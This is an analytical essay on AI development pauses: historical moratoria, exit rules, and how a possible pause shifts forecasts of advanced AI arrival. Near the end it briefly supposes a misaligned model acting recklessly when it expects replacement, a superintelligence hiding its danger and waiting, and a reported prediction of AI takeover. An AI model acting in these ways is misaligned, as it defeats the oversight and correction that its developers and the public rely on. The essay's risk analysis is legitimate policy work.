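Past halts to risky work offer a second way to estimate how long a pause would last. The seven in the table all began over fears about safety or nuclear weapons, and their dates are well documented.

| What stopped | Dates | Announced length | Actual length | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 to February 1975 | Until scientists had assessed the hazards | 7 months | Scientists agreed on safety rules |
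| US, Soviet and British nuclear tests | November 1958 to September 1961 | One year at first | 34 months | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| US nuclear tests | From October 1992 | Nine months | More than 30 years | Presidents kept extending it |
| US deepwater drilling | May to October 2010 | Six months | 4.5 months | Officials adopted new safety rules |
| Seven of Germany's oldest reactors | From March 2011 | Three months | Permanent | Parliament voted to close them for good |
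| Experiments to make bird flu spread more easily | January 2012 to January 2013 | 60 days | 12 months | Scientists judged that many countries had reviewed their rules |
| US funding for gain-of-function research on some viruses | October 2014 to December 2017 | Until the government had a new policy | 38 months | The government adopted a new review process |

Six of the seven moratoria lasted at least six months, five lasted at least a year and four lasted at least two years. So 80% of those that reached one year also reached two, which matches the most optimistic Swift Centre forecaster's answer. But the sample is tiny and may be skewed toward long moratoria, because people remember them better than short ones that ended on schedule. Each case is also a poor comparison for AI, for a different reason.

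**Recombinant DNA.** Biologists stopped combining certain genes from different organisms before anyone was harmed, as some AI researchers want to do with AI. They could resume within months because they already knew how to contain microbes, using sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. AI developers have no equally trusted way to contain a superintelligence. The biologists also gave up little money, since the biotechnology industry barely existed.

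The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961 is the closest match to a US–China pause, because rival powers stopped work that each considered vital to its security. President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year while the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban. He extended the American moratorium to the end of 1959, then said the United States was free to resume but would give notice first. For its last 20 months, the moratorium depended on little more than mutual restraint. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

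The comparison with nuclear testing is too optimistic in one way, because other countries could detect most large nuclear explosions from far away, while a training run can take place inside an ordinary-looking building. It may also be too pessimistic, because the main parties could keep designing weapons and preparing tests while testing was paused, whereas a strict AI pause would limit preparation as well as training.

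When officials paused gain-of-function research, experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, they stopped the work first and wrote the rules for resuming afterwards, as they would in a government-ordered AI pause. Writing the rules took more than three years. But the pause initially affected only 21 projects, and officials later let about ten of them continue. An AI pause would affect some of the world's most valuable companies, which would push much harder for officials to finish the rules.

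The 2010 drilling halt is a better guide to how commercial pressure affects a pause. Companies were paying for idle rigs, Gulf Coast politicians complained about lost jobs, and a court blocked the first version of the order within a month. The halt was the only one of the seven stops to end sooner than announced.

### Exit rules

Governments could set an AI pause to end on a fixed date, when developers meet a safety standard, when legislators fail to renew it, or when another party breaks the agreement. These rules differ mainly in what happens if nobody acts.

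| Exit rule | If nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Training resumes | The danger may remain |
| Safety standard | The pause continues | Developers may not know how to meet it, or officials may lower it |
| Vote to renew | Training resumes | Companies can lobby before every vote |
| Another party's failure to comply | The pause continues | Evidence of cheating may be ambiguous |

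A fixed term is the easiest rule to agree on because companies and investors can plan around it, but they can also prepare for the day it ends. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961 within days of announcing it would, and exploded the largest bomb in history less than two months later. AI companies could similarly spend a fixed pause planning a very large training run.

If a pause lasts until a safety standard is met, its length depends on what officials require. The government ended the gain-of-function pause once it had a procedure for reviewing each proposal, without requiring proof that the research was safe. An AI pause might last months if officials required only that auditors and tests be in place, but decades if they required strong evidence that superintelligence could be made safe.

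International approval of new models would be harder still. Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but wrote *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* in a personal capacity, thinks an international body could struggle to approve them unless its members shared their algorithms and other secrets. Governments could agree to a halt first and work out how to approve new models later, but they would need to settle this quickly if the halt started to fail.

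A pause that needs regular renewal votes stays under democratic control, and it can last for decades while few voters notice its cost. From the early 1980s, Congress used annual spending bills to ban new oil and gas leases off much of the US coast. It renewed the ban every year until 2008, when gasoline passed $4 a gallon and Congress let the ban expire. An AI pause would have more visible costs from the start, including lower share prices.

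Pause rules that depend on another party's behavior protect a developer from being the only one to stop. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one company stop frontier training first and resume if its pause does not lead others to stop. During the pause, the company would move staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them. It could define the pause around its own teams, which is simpler than writing one definition for the whole industry.

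Irving was replying to Scott Alexander, who had argued against unilateral pauses. Companies could instead each promise to stop if the others do, but Irving objects that they would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which they seldom do. His own exit rule has a milder version of this problem, because the company would have to decide how long to wait and whether a rival's partial stop was enough.

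False alarms could also end an international pause. Suppose inspectors had a 3% chance each month of wrongly accusing a country of cheating. Over two years, the chance of at least one false accusation would be about 52% (1 − 0.97²⁴). If any accusation automatically ended the pause, it would probably not last two years even if nobody cheated. To avoid this, governments would need time to investigate before they resumed training.

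Leaders may also continue a pause after they are entitled to end it. In July 1993 President Clinton extended the US nuclear test moratorium on the condition that no other country tested first. China tested in October, but Clinton kept the moratorium in place. Waiting posed little risk to the United States because it already had a large arsenal and data from about a thousand earlier tests. An AI developer with a lead of a few months would have less reason to wait.

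### A year or two, or a decade?

Amodei hopes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but this depends on researchers spending that time on alignment. He argues that extra time in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the day could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of advanced AI. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of evidence about what can go wrong.

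He wants any delay to be short, both because he fears authoritarian states would get ahead and because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He prefers the legal waiting period, and Gould and Bostock quote him comparing it to "a control rod" that keeps AI-driven research from accelerating out of control.

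But that waiting period would not produce the delay of a year or two that Amodei wants. Gould and Bostock's results for 14-day and 60-day waits imply about 1.9 days of delay for each additional day of waiting. If that rate held for longer waits, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months, and a two-year delay would require about a year. This is a rough extrapolation, especially for waits longer than the time between new models, but it suggests that the agency in Amodei's proposal would have to use its power to lengthen the wait substantially.

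The AI Futures Project thinks much more time is needed. Thomas Larsen, one of its researchers, wants advanced AI to develop over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo argues that society needs that time to address several problems besides loss of control, such as the concentration of power in a few companies and countries.

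Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even with the companies' "nebulous" plans to use AI to speed up safety research. If he is right, a two-year pause would end with the central problem unsolved. He and Amodei therefore disagree largely about how hard alignment is and how certain people should be before they continue. A pause could settle part of this disagreement, for example by showing whether a year of concentrated work made models much more reliable.

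The benefit of a pause depends on when it starts as well as how long it lasts. In an undated forum comment, Davidson preferred an international pause in two years to an immediate one. He thought the later pause might be ten times as beneficial because more capable AI could do much of the safety research during it. On that estimate, a one-year pause starting in two years would be as beneficial as a ten-year pause starting immediately.

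It is hard to recognize the right moment to pause, when AI is capable enough to help but not yet too dangerous to use. Davidson also conceded that arguing over the timing could be harmful if it made any pause less likely.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) rejects a full stop of any length. He thinks it would be a "blunder" to halt progress and then resume it in a worse position, for example with a smaller lead over rivals. He would instead combine limits on resources such as computing power, safety standards that developers must meet before continuing, and limits on how much progress they may make at a time. But he expects politicians who become alarmed before anyone has worked out the details to use blunter methods, such as closing one or two laboratories. In that case, a short pause could come first and last until officials replaced it with something like his system.

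### What would end a pause early, and what would extend it?

The pressure to end a pause would come from different sources over time. The table assumes the US government orders one in 2027.

| Time | What could end the pause | What could extend it |
|---|---|---|
| First weeks | Falling share prices; a court order | Public fear after a recent disaster |
| About 3 to 12 months | Chinese developers reaching the paused American frontier | China joining, or falling behind without new American models to copy |
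| After a year | Large computing bills; better methods that make the limits less effective | A working regulator; progress in treaty talks |
| January 2029 | A new president with different priorities | A law that the president cannot withdraw |

The second row matters most for a pause without China. Leicht thinks the American lead over China is now large enough for Congress or the president to restrict AI development without a deal. That lead may be enough to start a pause, but it would shrink while the pause lasted. A credible report that China had caught up would give American officials a strong reason to resume training.

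Better methods are the main limit on how long a joint pause could last, because they make any hidden chips more dangerous each year. Carlsmith thinks this could significantly shorten an agreement between governments that distrust each other. They might abandon it even if neither had caught the other cheating.

A pause might also end because it had worked. If a year passed without a serious incident, voters could conclude that the danger had been exaggerated, and companies could point to the medicines and profits they had lost. Another incident involving models already in use would strengthen support for the pause.

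Some people fear that a pause would never end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that a pause would probably bring a long "AI winter", because AI progress depends on a flow of investment that would be hard to restart, and without it only the slow improvement of chips would remain. This leaves out better training methods, which now contribute much of the progress. Companies could also keep selling their existing models during most kinds of pause, so investment would probably fall but not stop.

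Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, sees little risk of an extremely long stop, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology that could do so much good. The German reactors and the US nuclear tests show that a temporary stop can become permanent, but Germany had other sources of electricity, and American weapons scientists could use computer simulations. Companies would have no comparable substitute for better AI models, which supports Grace's view.

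### Could a short pause lead to a longer one?

Oscar argues that forecasters may underrate this possibility, since a short pause would give officials and legislators more time. It would also show that companies could stop training without the economy collapsing, which might weaken a common objection to stopping for longer.

Suppose that a three-month emergency stop is extended past its first term, with a 12% chance of ending in each later month. Its chance of lasting a full year would then be 32% (0.88⁹). If public support built up during the first three months cut the monthly risk to 6%, that chance would rise to 57% (0.94⁹), and a forecaster who ignored this effect would greatly underestimate the chance of a long pause.

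The argument has some historical support. Five of the seven moratoria in the table began with a fixed term, and four of those lasted longer than planned. The bird flu researchers planned to pause their work for 60 days but paused it for a year, because governments needed longer to review their rules. Less than two years after they resumed, the US government began its longer gain-of-function pause. Laboratory accidents in 2014 contributed more to that decision than the researchers' earlier pause did, but officials and scientists had already spent years debating the risks.

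Extra time may not produce an agreement, as the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests showed. Negotiators began work on a test ban when the moratorium started, but they had not reached a treaty when it collapsed almost three years later, mostly because they could not agree on inspections. They signed the 1963 treaty only after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened their leaders, and it left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

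A short pause could also make a longer one less likely. Carlsmith warns that a badly designed restriction could provoke a backlash or divide people along party lines without making AI safer. Companies that had stopped once, at great cost and for no visible benefit, would probably resist a second request.

The chance of an extension would depend heavily on how much preparation had been done before the pause began. Three months is enough time to amend and pass an existing bill after a disaster, but hardly enough to design an inspection system for two rival powers. If negotiators had already agreed on how to count chips and audit data centers, they could use a short pause to finish a deal. Otherwise the pause would probably expire before they agreed on inspections, unless the order imposing it kept it in force until the talks ended.

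## How does a possible pause change forecasts of when advanced AI arrives?

A possible pause makes the likely arrival of advanced AI later, but by less than the existing differences between forecasters' dates. When Oscar combined the Swift Centre panel's delay estimates with the AI Futures Project's forecasts, the median date for TED-AI became seven to nine months later. The effect on the chance of arrival in the next year or two is harder to estimate, because it depends on whether governments and companies are as likely to slow AI down when it advances quickly as when it advances slowly.

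### Adding delays to a no-pause forecast

The calculation needs a forecast that assumes no pause and a list of possible delays, with a probability for each. These must be delays to the arrival of advanced AI, not lengths of a pause, since Lifland estimates that a six-week pretraining stop costs only two or three days. If a pause causes a one-year delay, AI arrives by the end of 2029 only if it would otherwise have arrived by the end of 2028. The chance of arrival by a date T is therefore a sum over every possible delay d:

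P(arrival by T) = Σ P(delay of d) × P(no-pause arrival by T − d)

The example below uses invented round numbers. It assumes a 60% chance of no delay, a 30% chance of a one-year delay and a 10% chance of a two-year delay. It also assumes that advanced AI has no chance of arriving before 2027.

| By the end of | Chance without a pause | No delay | One-year delay | Two-year delay | Chance with possible delays |
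|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| 2028 | 60% | 36% | 12% | 0% | 48% |
| 2029 | 70% | 42% | 18% | 4% | 64% |
| 2030 | 80% | 48% | 21% | 6% | 75% |

For the end of 2029, the no-delay case contributes 0.6 × 70% = 42%. The one-year delay uses the no-pause chance for 2028 and contributes 0.3 × 60% = 18%. The two-year delay uses the no-pause chance for 2027 and contributes 0.1 × 40% = 4%. The total chance that advanced AI arrives by the end of 2029 is therefore 64%.

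If the probability that advanced AI has arrived rises evenly within each year, the possible pause makes the median arrival date later by about seven and a half months, moving it from the middle of 2028 to the middle of February 2029. That is more than the average delay of six months, even though most of these futures have no delay. If the no-pause date were known exactly, the median would move by the median delay, which is zero here. When that date is uncertain by several years, a minority of long delays can push a lot of probability past the old median, so the shift is usually closer to the average delay than to the median delay.

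The same calculation works for individual policies. Lifland expects a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days to delay TED-AI by about 3.5 to 5 months. Someone who gives such a law a 30% chance of passing in time would add about 1 to 1.5 months to the average delay.

### The published estimate of seven to nine months

Oscar did this calculation separately for each of the AI Futures Project's forecasters. He took the range of TED-AI dates that the project's model produced in August 2026 and adjusted it to match that forecaster's November median and chance of arrival by the end of 2027. He then added delays drawn from the Swift Centre panel's pooled forecast for deliberate pacing of any kind. These delays have a mean of about eight months and a median of about four. The project has not endorsed the result.

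In November, Lifland and colleagues gave chances of 35% to 65% that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. A forecaster at 50%, the middle of that range, has a median arrival date at the end of 2027. Adjusting for a possible pause would move that median to between the end of July and the end of September 2028.

Oscar also gives an example in which the chance that TED-AI has not arrived by the end of 2028 rises from about 20% to about 40%. He suggests that this could roughly double the value of work that needs a few years to produce results, because the world would be twice as likely to have those years before TED-AI arrives.

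Much of the shift comes from long delays that the panel thought unlikely. If the 19% of delays that last a year or more averaged two years, they would contribute about 4.6 months (0.19 × 24), more than half of the eight-month mean. A deal with China would make such delays easier to sustain, so someone who rules out a deal should expect a smaller shift.

The two inputs may also overlap. Oscar interprets the November forecasts as assuming no more pacing than in the recent past, so they already include some safety measures that slow companies down. Some panelists counted existing measures towards the delay and thought these might already guarantee a month of it. Counting that month twice would make the shift slightly too large.

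A larger problem is that the no-pause forecasts change quickly. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the project's forecasters, gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2029. By November 10, all the forecasters thought it would probably happen during 2027. Kokotajlo's median therefore moved by at least a year in under three months, more than the possible pause adds. Lifland and colleagues attribute the change mainly to METR's report on Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, there had been less than a 4% chance of that speedup by November.

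Technical assumptions can matter as much. In *AI Takeoff*, the LessWrong user ronbodkin (2026) adapted the project's model and got a TED-AI date of February 2029 without any pacing. The date moves 20 months earlier, to June 2027, if AI gets better much faster at judging which experimental gains will be useful in practice.

### Is a pause equally likely on every timeline?

Oscar's calculation assumes the same mix of delays whether TED-AI would otherwise arrive in mid-2027 or in 2035.

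Longer timelines give governments more time to act. Most of the powers in the SAFE AI draft, for example, would take effect too late to slow an AI that arrived in 2027.

But fast progress is more alarming. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted after METR's report that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and he called for a pause. A company or a president can respond to such alarm within days. Fast progress may therefore lead to short, improvised pauses. Laws and treaties could cause longer delays, but they need slower progress. Oscar expects the extra time from slow progress to matter more than the extra alarm from fast progress, but he left both effects out of his calculation.

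The invented example can show how this changes the forecast. Without a pause, AI arrives by the end of 2027 in 40% of futures. These are the fast futures in the next table. In the "slow futures" column, a delay occurs in 10% of fast futures and 60% of the others. In the "fast futures" column, a delay occurs in 70% of fast futures and 20% of the others. The overall chance of a delay is 40% in every column, and three-quarters of the delays last one year and the rest two.

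| Arrival by the end of | No pause | Delay equally likely | Delay likelier in slow futures | Delay likelier in fast futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40% | 24% | 36% | 12% |
| 2028 | 60% | 48% | 47% | 49% |
| 2029 | 70% | 64% | 61% | 67% |
| 2030 | 80% | 75% | 73% | 78% |
| Median | Mid-2028 | Mid-February 2029 | Mid-March 2029 | Late January 2029 |

The median forecast for when advanced AI arrives hardly changes, but the chance that it arrives in 2027 ranges from 12% to 36%. If governments need time to act, a possible pause does little to reduce the chance of a very early arrival and mostly lengthens timelines that were already longer.

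The median is less stable for someone who expects AI very soon. A forecaster at the top of the AI Futures Project's range gives a 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. If 40% of futures have a delay of at least a year, regardless of timeline, that chance falls to 39% (0.65 × 0.6) and the median moves into 2028. If only 10% of the futures where TED-AI would otherwise arrive before 2028 have such a delay, the chance falls to 58.5% and the median stays in 2027. If Oscar is right that longer timelines make pacing more likely, a shift of seven to nine months is probably too large for the project's most bullish forecasters.

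The panelists' answers also depend on when they expect TED-AI. Those with the shortest timelines tended to give lower chances of a government-mandated delay, so anyone who accepts the project's early dates might do better to use their answers. If that halved the average delay, the shift in the forecast would shrink to roughly four months.

### Why dangerous futures may have more pauses

To see how a pause affects the risk of an AI catastrophe, someone might estimate the average risk with and without a pause, then weight each estimate by how likely that scenario is. Oscar argues that the result would be too pessimistic, because more dangerous AI is more likely to cause major warning shots, which lead to major slowdowns. Futures without a pause are therefore somewhat safer than average.

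In the invented example below, half of all futures are dangerous and half are safer, and a pause in either kind halves the risk of catastrophe.

| | Dangerous futures | Safer futures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without a pause | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Risk with a pause | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| Chance of a pause | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| Overall risk | 41.25% | 9.75% | 25.5% |

The risk is 25.5%, lower than the 27% from weighting the average risks (0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 30%), because pauses happen mostly in the dangerous futures, where they prevent the most harm.

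The same link between danger and pauses can make a pause look less useful than it is. In the example, catastrophe occurs in 22.5% of futures with a pause and about 26% of those without one. A forecaster who compared only these numbers would conclude that pausing cuts the risk by about a seventh, when it actually halves the risk in every future where it happens.

Alexander uses an election to illustrate the general problem. A bad economy might help the Democrats win and then continue after they take office. A forecaster could then correctly say that a bad economy is more likely if the Democrats win, even if their win does nothing to cause one. The remedy is to compare cases that are otherwise alike. Within the dangerous half of the pause example, a pause lowers the risk from 50% to 25%, which is its real effect.

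This selection effect depends on dangerous AI revealing that it is dangerous. Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (2026) gives a 50% probability that a warning shot will come before humans lose any plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. A warning shot here is an event that frightens people about AI as much as the September 11 attacks frightened them about terrorism. Such an event could happen because a misaligned model that expects its developer to replace it soon might act recklessly rather than wait. But a superintelligence might emerge inside a laboratory before anyone has given AI control of dangerous systems, and be clever enough to wait.

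If the most dangerous systems are also the best at hiding, pauses might happen mostly in the safer futures, and a year without a warning shot would be little reassurance. Swapping the two chances of a pause in the example raises the overall risk to 28.5%, above the simple estimate of 27%.

### How published forecasts treat a pause

Adding a delay for a possible pause makes sense only if the forecast doesn't already include one, and forecasters don't always make clear whether it does. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their earlier forecasts had been ambiguous. Their supplementary material implied that they had allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention, but they had given the matter little thought, and some of them had assumed there would be no such slowdowns. Their forecasts now assume that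 AI advances as fast as is technically feasible.

The change makes their 2025 forecasts harder to compare with the latest ones. When they published their *AI 2027* scenario, Eli Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the group's model gave December 2028. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, he chose the later date because the model might have unknown flaws. It is unclear whether he also allowed for political delay. The group's shift to earlier dates between August and November 2026 is easier to interpret because both forecasts exclude a deliberate slowdown.

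Other forecasters state that their dates assume no slowdown. ronbodkin's date applies "absent any pacing". Mowshowitz puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, provided "we do nothing to slow down". He says pacing or a pause would lengthen these timelines, but does not say by how much.

If a forecast doesn't say whether it accounts for a pause, the forecaster's reasons for later dates can show whether it does. Alexander gives AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His reasons for a late arrival are technical obstacles and a shortage of computing power. He treats regulation separately, as something that could slow the use of AI after it exists, so his dates probably don't account for a pause. He also says he mostly defers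 to the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts were unclear on this point until August.

Alexander thinks that if the United States decided today that it wanted a pause and approached China, there is a 15% chance the two would agree on a well-designed one acceptable to most of the AI safety community. The overall chance of such a deal also depends on how likely the United States is to try. If that were 20%, the chance of a deal would be 3% (0.2 × 0.15). But Alexander's estimate excludes the effect of warning shots, which might persuade an American government to try and could also make China more willing to agree.

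A forecasting question's resolution criteria usually determine whether the forecast should account for a possible pause. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that AGI has arrived. A pause would delay that agreement, so a careful answer already accounts for the chance of one. The same applies to a Metaculus question, listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, that asks when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". Because the system must be publicly announced, a halt to releases could delay the date even if a company had already built it.

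It is sometimes unclear whether a forecast accounts for a possible pause. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, the philosopher Toby Ord says transformative AI is probably a decade away. He also thinks a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the United States and China are possible. His forecast could be a purely technical estimate, or it could include some chance of government intervention.

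| Forecast | Milestone | Estimate | Does it include a possible pause? | Add a delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No | Yes |
| ronbodkin, November 2026 | TED-AI | February 2029 | No | Yes |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Under 50% in 2027 | No | Yes |
| Alexander, 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge work | Median 2034 | Probably not | Probably |
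| *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, July 2026 | Transformative AI | About a decade away | Unclear | Unclear |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, as judged by the panel | Median 2050 | Yes | No |

Different assumptions about a pause explain little of the gap between the earliest and latest dates in the table, 2027 and 2050. An average delay of eight months would barely narrow it. For a pause to explain the gap, the experts who answered 2050 would have to expect one lasting decades. They more likely expect the technology itself to take longer, or define AGI more strictly.
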